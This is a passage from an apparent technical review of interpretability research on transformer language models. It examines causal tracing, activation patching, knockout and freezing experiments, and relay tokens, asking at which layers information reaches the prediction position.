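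The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Park and Jo split the facts into three groups by the model's confidence in the right answer. Across these groups, restoring the best state at the subject's last token recovered 65% to 86% of the loss in LLaMA and 17% to 31% in LLaDA. The gap was smaller, but still present, among facts on which the two models were about equally confident. The LLaDA figures are also far below the 70% to 90% that Guo and colleagues obtained for the same model family. However, the size of an indirect effect depends a good deal on how the input is corrupted and which states are restored. Park and Jo added noise and restored only the subject's last token, whereas Guo and colleagues used mask tokens and restored the whole subject.

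The multilingual models that Fierro and colleagues studied depart further from the original pattern. In XGLM (32 layers), EuroLLM (42 layers) and mT5, an encoder-decoder model, both attention and MLPs had strong effects at the prediction position shortly before the final layers. XGLM had no early MLP site, even in English. A late MLP effect fits poorly with the idea that attention copies a finished answer, so Fierro and colleagues projected each component's output onto the vocabulary to check. In the two decoder-only models, for most languages, MLPs at the last position often produced the answer when no earlier attention layer had done so. In English, attention still produced it in most cases. Attention may therefore deliver the answer itself in some cases and only the information needed to form it in others, and a late site is compatible with both.

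Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the division of labour between early MLPs and late attention is less stable than the averages suggest. When they reproduced the average for facts, they found a weak but visible MLP effect at the late site, and many individual facts didn't show the division at all.

They then traced grammatical agreement. In determiner-noun agreement, where "those" calls for "horses" and not "horse", the two-site pattern disappeared, possibly because the decisive word is only a word or two before the predicted one, which leaves little distance between the early and late sites. In subject-verb agreement the pattern was faint and its order was different, with the effect of attention peaking around layer 25 of 48 and that of the MLPs at layers 30 to 35. If the attention peak marks when the subject's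 grammatical number reaches the prediction position, most of that information arrived before the upper layers, where MLPs then processed it. That would favour the view that the upper layers work on information already present, rather than bring it in from earlier positions, although a peak in an average heatmap is weak evidence for a sequence of events.

The individual traces in the appendix to Meng and colleagues' paper also vary. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame". When they picked the best window of MLP outputs separately for each text, the average probability rose to 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Part of that difference comes from taking the maximum of many noisy values.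 The rest suggests that the model processes different facts in different places, and the layer at which facts reach the prediction position could easily vary too.

### Noise, swapped prompts and the choice of metric

Adding noise to an embedding gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Swapping the subject for a similar one instead keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", restoring windows of five MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the indirect effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak barely stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

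Noise may disrupt the model's mechanisms as well as remove information. The evidence comes from GPT-2 small, tested on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". At the last token, certain attention heads, known as name movers, copy the correct name from earlier in the sentence. On clean prompts, they put 58% of their attention on that name. When a swap changed which name was correct, the heads behaved normally and attended to the new correct name. When noise was added instead, they divided their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads fully repaired the prediction in swapped prompts, but only about half repaired it in noisy ones.

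Still, Zhang and Nanda say they don't consider the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapped prompts gave sharper peaks than noise did. Their factual experiments restored MLP outputs, mostly at the subject. These experiments therefore cast doubt on the height of the peak at the early site but don't test the attention peak around layer 32. The fixed ends of the curves don't depend on the corruption method, as long as the last token stays intact.

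Swapping also has a limitation, because it can't locate components that both prompts need equally. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging one for the other can locate the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a component that registers that the answer is a country. Noise on the name might remove both kinds of information. A curve from swapped prompts therefore tracks the arrival of only the information that distinguishes the two subjects, which may be much less than what the model has gathered about the sentence.

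Noise also has to be strong enough. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a finding by Zhang and Nanda that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly below the original level. Meng and colleagues had also reported that with a third of their noise, the total effect became too small to analyse. However, the subject's last token remained important when they also corrupted the token after the subject, and when they drew noise that matched the actual distribution of the embeddings.

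The measured success of a restoration also depends on the metric, because a probability responds very unevenly to changes in the scores behind it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J in which noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. The log-odds, defined as the logarithm of p / (1 − p), follow the scores more closely, and in this example they fell from about 2.5 to −6.9. A restored state that brought the log-odds halfway back, to −2.2, would raise the probability only to about 0.10, which is about 11% of the probability lost.

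A probability curve can therefore stay flat while information is already arriving, then rise steeply once the right answer starts to overtake other candidates. This would make the transfer look later and more sudden than it is. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. The choice of measure also changed the relative importance of positions in their experiments on GPT-2 XL. When they swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times that at its middle tokens measured by probability, and 1.2 times measured by score difference. Fierro and colleagues used scores for the same reason.

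### Windows of layers and self-repair

Restoring ten layers together can produce a higher peak than the summed effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers at the subject's last token one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of joint restoration. The joint peaks were 1.4 to 1.75 times as high. They suggest that restoring a window of layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that several layers may together achieve something that none achieves alone. In the second case, the higher peak reflects a real effect of the whole window, which can't be attributed to any single layer.

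When Guo and colleagues restored windows of ten layers in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, they found a second peak at the subject in layers 18 to 25. The peak vanished when they restored single layers, and no MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. They concluded that the peak was a sum of many small contributions and not a second place where the model looks up the fact.

The large effect of restoring the late attention window in GPT-2 XL could come from one strong layer or from ten weak ones. Meng and colleagues' main experiment restored one hidden state at a time, so its curves don't have this ambiguity. The experiment didn't need windows because each hidden state already contains the running total of all the layers below.

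Restoration effects at different layers can't be added together, because the later layers carry on what the earlier ones supplied. In LLaDA-8B, restoring the early layers at the subject recovered 95% of the loss, and restoring only layers 18 to 25 recovered 101%. A large indirect effect means that a clean state is enough to bring the answer back, but the model may not need that state, because the same information may be available elsewhere. Attention knockout is better suited to showing what the model needs.

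Later layers can also compensate for an intervention, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. If an experimenter disables an attention head, heads in later layers may make up for part of the loss, so the disabled head looks less important than it was. Restoration is less vulnerable to this than removal because the experimenter puts clean information back and leaves every component working. But later layers still respond to the restored state, and some counteract it. GPT-2 small, for example, has heads at the last token that lower the score of the correct name. An indirect effect therefore depends on both what a state contains and how the rest of the network responds to it. Fewer layers remain to respond near the top, so self-repair should distort the early site more than the late one.

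### Localisation and editing

Meng and colleagues also supported their account of the early site with an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model completes the prompt with, for instance, "Paris" instead of "Seattle". They chose the layer from the restoration results, and the edits worked, which suggested that they had found where the model stores the fact.

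Hase and colleagues tested this inference fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they measured the restoration effect at each layer and the success of an edit there. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration effect raised this to 94.8%. Average editing scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, including layers far from where the restoration effect was strongest.

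They then changed the editing task to resemble restoration more closely. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even when the subject was noisy. Restoration results now helped predict editing success, but they explained only about 3% of additional variance.

They themselves draw a fairly mild conclusion from the result, that the restoration findings remain valid but successful edits no longer count as confirmation of them. Restoration measures where a forward pass carries information about a fact, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the output, and the two locations need not match. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Park and Jo drew the same conclusion in 2026. In their models, the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the early site, so they chose layers by testing them.

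These edits are limited evidence against the hypothesis about upper layers, because they all change MLP weights and not the attention that brings the answer to the prediction position. The original proposal had two parts, recall at the subject and copying at the end, and editing tested only the recall. The evidence for copying in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL is still the attention window around layer 32, which is inconclusive because it begins four layers too early.

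## Restoration on other kinds of text, and gathering points before the last token

The attention peak around layer 32 of GPT-2 XL was measured on factual prompts. Other predictions depend on different information, which may reach the last token at a different layer, or only after an earlier token has collected it.

### Memorised phrases and recalled facts

GPT-2 XL can complete some phrases by rote, such as "From Wikipedia, the free". In a forum post, a researcher who had replicated parts of Meng and colleagues' experiment compared such phrases with factual prompts. The sample was small, about 40 prompts of three types. For each prompt, the researcher added noise to one token and restored hidden states one at a time. The handover is the range of layers where restoration stops working at the noised token and starts working at the last token.

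| Type of prompt | Example | Approximate layers of the handover (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised string, not ordinary English | ".co." → "uk" | 7–13 |
| Memorised English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | 15–22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | 25–35 |

For memorised strings, the handover ends long before the last third of the model, which starts at layer 33. For facts, it continues only a few layers into the last third, roughly to where Meng and colleagues found their attention peak. Attention weights on undamaged prompts differed weakly in the same direction. The last token attended to the subject at slightly later layers in factual prompts, but the difference was clear in only a few heads.

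The researcher was fairly confident of the trend but not of its cause. Factual prompts tend to have more words between the subject and the end, although checks on a few prompts suggested that this distance makes little difference. A more serious problem is that factual prompts are also harder for the model, and restoration curves based on probability rise earlier for confident predictions. Suppose noise lowers the log-odds of the right answer to −6 in two prompts, from 6 in an easy one and from 0 in a harder one. When 60% of the lost log-odds have returned, the easy prompt has recovered 77% of its lost probability and the harder one only 16%. The easy prompt would therefore appear to have an earlier transfer layer even if information arrived at the same rate in both. Measuring scores instead of probabilities would help to separate the two explanations.

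### Recall, rules of thumb and guesses

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, argue that earlier tracing experiments mixed such cases. Of 1,209 facts in a standard test set that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, they judged that the model probably used surface cues for 510 and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorised.

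They built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL and for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 (2023). For exact recall, the model had to answer correctly about a well-known subject and give the same answer across paraphrases, with no obvious cue in the wording. For heuristics, they used invented names, since the model can't have memorised anything about them. Guesses were answers of the right type that changed when the question was reworded. The generic text came from Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a fact.

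Restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL produced a clear peak at the subject's last token in the middle layers only for exact recall. Guesses and generic text instead produced a strong peak at the prompt's last token in late layers, and this peak was much smaller for exact recall. The late peak can't come from information arriving from other words, because MLPs don't move information between tokens. It suggests that when the model has no memorised answer, the upper layers compute one from information already at the last token.

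The words that matter also differ between types of prediction. When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject, the probability of the predicted token fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. It didn't fall for heuristics. A small classifier could identify the type of prediction from the restoration effects at three tokens with 72% to 78% accuracy across the three models, compared with 25% by chance.

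Averaging can hide these differences. A roughly equal mixture of recall, heuristics and guesses gave nearly the same results as the original experiments, although about two thirds of the mixture was not recall. The categories are imperfect because the filters missed some heuristic answers. Results within a category also varied with the prediction's probability, so confidence may explain part of the difference between categories here too.

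### Two arrival times in one prompt

The answer to "Who was president in 2023?" depends on both an office and a date. In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced the two separately in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from 2024. Using 500 facts that change over time, they added noise to the subject in some runs and to the time expression in others.

The date reached the last token before the subject did. Attention began to carry the date there around layer 5, with the strongest effects in layers 10 to 15, and carried the subject there in layer 16. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last third of the model starts at about layer 21, well after both arrivals. The subject may take longer because the model has to look something up first, which it doesn't need to do for a year. A possible sign of this lookup is that restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token worked best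 in layers 4 to 8.

Huang and colleagues also compared the last token's states in pairs of prompts that differed only in the date. The cosine similarity between the paired states rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers and fell to about 0.70 in the upper ones. They suggest that information about the shared subject dominates the state when it arrives, and that the date then shapes the answer in later layers. On this account, the upper layers combine two pieces of information that are already present.

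Huang and colleagues also cut the attention route for the date in a model they had edited to store two answers for one subject. Cutting it in layers 2 to 8 reduced a score for giving the right answer at each date from 74 to 23. Cutting it in layers 9 to 15 left the score intact, even though restoration had worked best there, and so did cutting it in layers 16 to 31. These later layers may only repeat date information that had already arrived. An unedited model might depend on other layers.

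Together, these studies suggest that the transfer layer depends on the piece of information and the kind of prompt, so a model is unlikely to have a single one.

### How to recognise a relay

In direct collection, the last token attends to the relevant words and combines their information. In a relay, an earlier token gathers the information, and the last token gets it by attending to that token. Factual prompts contain a short relay, since the representation of "Needle" must incorporate "The Space" before the model can recall where the landmark is. Relays might be common if, as Ju and colleagues speculated, attention spreads context knowledge to more and more tokens.

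An earlier token acts as a relay only if it holds information that came from other words and the prediction depends on the copy held there. Showing that dependence requires an intervention.

### The last piece of a split word

The shortest relay is within a single word that the tokenizer has split. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that the last piece comes to represent the whole word. Their main results are for Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers.

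In one experiment, researchers split words that normally have a token of their own, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They checked which entry in the model's input vocabulary was closest to the state at the last piece. By layer 8, the closest entry was usually the original word. The share of words for which this was true peaked at more than 80% in layer 15 and declined in higher layers, possibly because the state was turning into a prediction of the next token.

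Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for words that have no token of their own. They copied the state at the word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases, although the new prompt contained none of its pieces. For about 23% of the words, no layer's state worked.

The gathering seems to happen very early. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a split word attended to the preceding tokens more than an unsplit word did, and in the layers above it attended to them less. This agrees with the earlier finding that, in the same model, layer 1 attention accounts for much of the difference between two split words. MLPs then appear to retrieve the word, since for 85% of words an MLP output pointed to the whole word before the state did.

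Kaplan and colleagues also added such states to the model's vocabulary, so that one vector could replace several tokens. Performance on Wikipedia text stayed the same or improved slightly, so the gathered state is sufficient for ordinary prediction. Each state holds only a word rather than a whole sentence. The result shows that models can collect information before the last token, and that for single words they finish long before the upper layers.

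### The end of the relation phrase

In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the words after the name form the relation phrase, which specifies the fact to be recalled. One of these words could act as a relay by collecting the meaning of the phrase for the last token to read. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested these words by adding noise to the relation phrase instead of the subject and restoring attention and MLP outputs.

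Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the indirect effect averaged over layers was 2.23% at the last token of the phrase and no more than 0.06% at any other position. GPT-J had a similar gap, 3.15% against 0.06%. In Llama-2 7B, the effects were tiny at every position, at 0.06% and 0.02%.

This is weaker evidence for a gathering point than it looks, because the last token of the phrase, "of", is also the last token of the prompt, where the prediction is made and every route has to end. The noise also damaged "of" itself, so a clean output there may partly repair the word's own meaning as well as what it had collected from "citizen". The small effects elsewhere don't rule out a relay, because even if "citizen" had gathered something useful, a damaged "of" might not attend to it properly.

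Liu and colleagues describe relational knowledge as being "aggregated" at the last token. Using the logit lens, they found that the share of words related to the relation, such as possible nationalities, rose until about layer 36 of 48. Blocking MLP outputs at the last token reduced this share much more than blocking attention did. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from MLPs looking up associations at the last token, which isn't aggregation in the sense of collecting information from other positions.

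### Commas as a store of sentiment

Punctuation is a better place to look for a relay because a comma has no sentiment or factual content of its own. If the state at a comma holds a review's sentiment, attention must have brought it there from other words.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, first looked for a direction in the hidden state that represents sentiment. If v is a unit vector pointing from negative to positive, the sentiment of a state h is the dot product h · v. They estimated v in several ways from states at adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible" and got similar results. To remove sentiment from a state, one can delete only its component along v.

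In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, a circuit of nine attention heads accounted for most of the model's ability to complete prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The circuit brought sentiment to the last token, "is", both directly and through a relay. Some heads at "is" read "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly. Two heads in the eighth layer wrote sentiment to the second "movie", and later heads at "is" read it from there.

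Any head that reads the summary at "movie" must be in layers 9 to 12, the last third of GPT-2 small. For the transfer claim, this means that the upper layers do bring in information from another position here, but lower layers have already collected it.

In real text, the evidence for gathering points concerns commas. Tigges and colleagues tested a Pythia model on movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Deleting the sentiment direction throughout the model removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and deleting it only at commas removed 36%. If a classifier had 90% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%, these losses would lower its accuracy to about 60% and 76%. Changing the model's states in this way gives much stronger evidence that commas relay sentiment than decoding sentiment from them would. A large part of the effect still comes from other positions, including the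 emotional words themselves.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that punctuation and small words such as "the" store context in general. They trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the states at a single token. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation, and nouns gave some of the worst results. The method pools the states from all layers, so it can't show at which layer the context arrives. Context may also be harder to reconstruct from a noun's state because more of that state represents the noun itself.

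To test whether the models depend on these tokens, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the input. Across four models, removing punctuation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which hides facts in long texts. Removing articles didn't always lower accuracy. Llama-3-8B scored 0.389 on BABILong without them and 0.388 with them. These experiments don't isolate the effect of stored context, because a comma also marks where a clause ends, and a text without commas is harder to parse whether or not the commas hold a summary. An intervention like the one on sentiment, which leaves the text intact and changes only the states, would be more convincing.

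### Boxes without a running inventory

If models routinely summarised the text so far, they should do so in a task that calls for a running record. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then changes to them, with sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each text ends with a query like "Box 1 contains the".

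They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B (2023), which has 40 layers. When applied to the last token, a probe for the location of each object stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. A probe for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% by chance. Probing the full stop after the last change worked no better than probing the last token, so the contents of the boxes don't seem to be stored in the punctuation. Linear probes can miss information in a more complicated form, but a usable inventory of seven boxes would probably have been easier to detect.

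The model doesn't seem to work through the changes layer by layer at the last token either. If it did, the earlier contents of the queried box should be readable in lower layers than the final contents. Instead, the probes for earlier contents did best around the same layers as the probe for the final contents, and were less accurate. Tang and colleagues conclude that the last token collects the relevant information in parallel once the text identifies the queried box.

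Their analysis of individual attention heads qualifies this picture. To answer with an object that the text has placed in Box 1, the model first needs to know where in the text to look:

1. In early layers, heads at the earlier mention of the box number pick up the position of the object.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the query read this position.
3. Also in middle layers, heads at the last token read it from the query's box number.
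4. In later layers, other heads at the last token use the position to attend to the object and raise its score.

The object's address thus goes through a relay, while the object itself comes directly from the word that names it. An experiment that measured only when the object's name arrives would show a late transfer, even though earlier layers had already done much of the computation needed to find the object.

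Removal involves another small relay, in which the word for a removed object picks up a mark that lowers the object's chance of appearing in the answer. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark at that word in early layers, the model listed the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect. Because the mark isn't tied to a box, it causes a predictable error that a correct running inventory would prevent. If a text puts a hat in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. On 300 such texts, CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the object in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

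### What "not" does before the last token

A model can't complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by adding up separate associations with "not" and "amphibian", because "not" isn't associated with any particular animal. The model must combine the two words somewhere. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for where this happens in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers.

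By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell from the last token of "amphibian", with nearly perfect accuracy, whether the prompt contained "not". To find when the result reaches the end of the prompt, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention at the last token in a moving window of layers, so that it could attend only to itself and to the first token, which holds no useful content. Llama's accuracy fell sharply when the window was around layer 14, rose when it was around layer 17, and changed little when it was in much later layers.

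They then applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the last token. For prompts about things that are "not gas", these outputs favoured "solid". Another language model judged that in more than 80% of examples, at least one such word ranked in the top ten in some layer from 10 to 18, most often layer 14. This test is lenient because it allows many chances for a match, but it supports the view that attention delivers a combined meaning and not just the separate words. The outputs also suppressed words related to the negated concept in more than 30% of examples.

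This makes negation a fairly good example of a relay. The evidence still lacks an intervention on the state at "amphibian" to show that the last token depends on the combination formed there.

Even so, the models often answer incorrectly. Llama chose the right answer over the wrong one on only 50.5% of negated prompts, because some attention heads in layers above the useful ones promote familiar associations such as "frog". Disabling attention from a suitable layer upwards raised Llama's accuracy to 67.8% and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they tested on. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 seem to turn the delivered meaning into specific answers. For negation, then, the upper layers already receive the necessary information, and attention there adds little that helps.

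### Sentiment across a whole review

The studies so far used short texts, and a summary of several sentences would be closer to what people usually mean by sentence-level aggregation. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing to 100 reviews of five or more sentences, using LLaMa-7B and Alpaca-7B (both 2023). They added noise to the review and restored states to see how much each sentence contributed to the predicted star rating.

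The experiment tested whether the models follow the peak-end rule from psychology, by which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. When the prompt described the rating as coming before the review, the most intense sentence had 3% more effect than the average sentence in LLaMa and 39% more in Alpaca. Neither model gave the final sentence the weight the rule predicts.

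The published attribution measures how much the rating depends on each sentence, but it can't show where the model combines the sentences, because it sums the effects of restoring first-layer states over each sentence. Restoring a sentence's states after the first layer is almost the same as removing the noise from its words, and all the later layers can still carry the information to the last token by any route. The result would therefore look much the same whether the model combined the sentences in layer 10 or in layer 30. Curves over all layers, like those Guo and colleagues plotted, would distinguish these cases.

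### Which tasks use a relay

The evidence for a relay is strongest for split words and sentiment, because changing or transplanting the gathered state changes what the model does. Negation probably uses a relay too. In the box task, the model uses a relay for the object's address but collects the object directly. GPT-2 small gets sentiment both directly from emotional words and from its summary at "movie". Neither the relation-phrase experiment nor the study of whole reviews distinguishes a relay from direct collection. Where a relay exists, attention at the last token may copy something that already depends on several words, so a late transfer doesn't imply that the upper layers combined them.

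## Removing attention in the upper layers

Removing attention tests the transfer claim more directly than restoration does, because it shows what is necessary for the prediction, not only what is sufficient to recover it. If attention in the upper layers brings necessary information to the prediction position, then blocking attention to earlier tokens in those layers must damage the prediction.

If removing attention from the upper layers leaves a prediction unchanged, the information it depends on had probably already reached the position making the prediction. However, the upper layers may have been supplying the same information again, and self-repair can hide a real loss. A failed prediction is weaker evidence that the removed attention was needed, because the remaining layers now receive states unlike any in their training and may fail for that reason alone.

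### Blocking one position from another

Attention knockout extends the causal mask. The experimenter also sets M_ij to minus infinity for a chosen earlier token in a window of layers.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues applied this method to factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked the last token's attention to the subject, and separately to the other words, in a window of layers that they moved through the model. The probability of the answer fell when they blocked the words that express the relation in earlier layers, and when they blocked the subject in later ones, in the middle to upper layers. This order makes sense because the last token can pick out the right property of the landmark only if it already holds information about which property is needed. The result supports a fairly late transfer of the subject's information, but the middle to upper layers lie on both sides of the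 start of the last third, as did the attention peak from the restoration experiments.

Masking a token also increases the attention weights on the other tokens, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one. Suppose a head at "downtown" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Needle", 0.3 to "The" and 0.1 to "is". Masking "Needle" raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The head then writes two and a half times as much of "The" and "is" as before, which could disturb the prediction even if "Needle" had contributed nothing useful. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a method called attention lobotomy, which sets the weight to zero after the softmax and so leaves the other weights at 0.3 and 0.1.

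### Damaging every earlier token at once

When a single link between two tokens is blocked, information can still pass through the tokens in between. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz prevented this by changing the states of every token before the current one, from a chosen layer k upwards. They tested three 32-layer models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, on three text tasks: 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a given paragraph, and 100 news articles to summarise. Because these models did very badly at arithmetic, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested that on Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, using 1,320 sums and differences of two or three single-digit numbers. They didn't retrain any of the models.

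To add noise, they replaced each earlier token's state at layer k with a meaningless vector of the same length, either by shuffling the entries of the original state or by drawing new ones at random. They then ran the layers above k as normal. Each layer only adds to the state below it, so the original content doesn't come back at those positions.

In the freezing experiment, they instead copied each earlier token's layer k state to all the layers above. The current token went through every layer and could still attend to the frozen states.

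A third intervention skipped attention from a given layer upwards and kept only the MLPs. A fourth, used for the capitals, replaced the states at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt.

Freezing is much milder than noise because it keeps the information the earlier tokens already hold and only stops later layers from updating it. Suppose that in GPT-2 XL, "Needle" holds the answer "Seattle" by layer 20, and a head in layer 37 copies it to "downtown". If an experimenter freezes the earlier tokens at layer 24, the head can still copy the city from "Needle", and the model may well still predict it. With noise at layer 24, the city is gone before the head can copy it. A model could therefore depend entirely on copying in its upper layers and still pass the freezing test. Robustness to freezing shows that the upper layers needn't process the earlier tokens any further, but it provides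 little evidence about whether the last token still needs information from them, which is what the transfer claim is about.

Noise has the opposite weakness, because it can do harm even in layers where the model needs nothing from earlier tokens. The attention heads keep running, so they may copy noise into a state that was fine. The noise also affects the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink. If its small value vector becomes a large random one, those heads start to output noise.

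### Where the four models became robust

The table gives the approximate layer, out of 32, from which each model matched its unmodified score.

| Task and model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, three text models | 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| SQuAD, Llama2-7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi-6B | 25 | never | never |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 30 | never | never |
| Arithmetic, Llemma-7B | 16 | last 10% of layers | never |

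The models behaved similarly on the capitals task. From about halfway up, they did not need further processing of the earlier tokens, and in roughly the top 30% of the layers they did not need the tokens' content. In most cases, accuracy was close to chance up to a critical layer and rose steeply after it. This layer ranged from 8 for Llama2-7B with freezing to 25 for Yi-6B with shuffled states.

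Between the freezing threshold (about layer 15) and the noise threshold (the low twenties), the models apparently still used the earlier tokens, but partly processed representations of them were good enough.

Swapping the countries gave a similar boundary. The models answered "Paris" when the "France" states were inserted in lower layers and "Rome" when they were inserted in about the top third. On its own, this would show only the depth at which the word "Italy" stops mattering. By then, information about the country might have moved to a later token, such as the question mark, and might still be reaching the last token from there. The noise experiment makes that unlikely for capitals, because it also wiped out the question mark and the models still answered correctly from about the same depth.

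For this task, the presence claim holds, but the transfer claim mostly fails. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose a general two-phase account in which the model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then consolidates it at the current token.

The other tasks fit this account less well. On SQuAD, Llama2-7B's results were similar to those on capitals, and some late interventions slightly raised its score. Yi-6B and Mistral-7B never fully recovered from noise, although their accuracy jumped from chance level between layers 15 and 23. Freezing lowered Mistral-7B's performance up to layer 30, so the model also needed nearly all its layers to process the paragraph.

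In summarisation, Llama2-7B tolerated freezing in about the last 30% of its layers, and Mistral-7B nearly reached its normal score. Noise substantially lowered both models' scores. The results for Yi-6B are unclear because the paper reports in one place that it matched its normal score under every intervention and in another that it did not withstand noise.

The difference may come from the length of the output. The interventions applied to every token except the current one, so in a summary they would also have damaged the words the model had just written. A poor summary might mean that the upper layers still need the article, or only that they need the words just written. The capitals task mostly avoids this problem because its answers are short.

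### Arithmetic with and without late attention

Llemma-7B was the clearest exception. Freezing from layer 16 did no harm, but adding noise was harmful except in the last 10% of the layers. So the last token seems to read the numbers, or something computed from them, through most of the upper half. Skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance in every case. The trends were similar for two and three numbers, although the longer problems were much harder for the model.

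Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, got almost the opposite result with three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from 2024. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 215+208 =", and the model's tokenizer encodes each three-digit answer as a single token.

Yan first copied states between two prompts with different sums. Copying only the last token's state never made the model give the other prompt's sum when done after layer 16 or below, but always did after layer 17 or above. Copying the states of all the other tokens instead worked about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never from layer 17 on.

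Next, Yan set the output of every attention step to zero from a given layer to the top, using problems the model normally solves.

| Layers without attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 18–32 | at least 99.9% |
| 17–32 | about 0% |

Yan describes attention as dispensable beyond layer 16, but these accuracies show that the model still needs it in layer 17. With that correction, the two experiments agree closely. The information needed for the sum reaches the last token in layer 17, just past the middle of the stack and before the upper layers, which start at about layer 22. Yan could also change a single digit of the answer, for instance turning 423 into 453, by shifting the last token's state in the later layers. This is a clear case of the upper layers holding information at the last token without having to bring it in from other tokens, at least for one-token answers in one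 model.

Removing attention ruined arithmetic in Llemma-7B but left it untouched in Llama-3-8B. The models also differ greatly in skill. Llemma-7B solved about 80% of the two-number problems and 50% of the three-number ones, whereas Llama-3-8B got about 99% right and Yan discarded the rest. A prediction that barely beats its competitors is easier to overturn, so the difference in skill may account for some of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain why Llemma-7B fell to chance.

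The tasks also differ, since Llemma-7B had to subtract as well as add, with up to three numbers per problem. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to use attention through the top layers because every token matters in such a problem. But every token also matters in three-digit addition, and Llama-3-8B has gathered the information it needs from them by layer 17.

Their explanation also fits poorly with their own noise results. In the last 10% of the layers, Llemma-7B tolerated meaningless states at every earlier token, so it can't have needed their content there. If skipping attention in those layers broke the model, something else must have caused the failure. For example, attention also transforms a token's own state and adds the result back, which noise at earlier tokens leaves intact but skipping removes.

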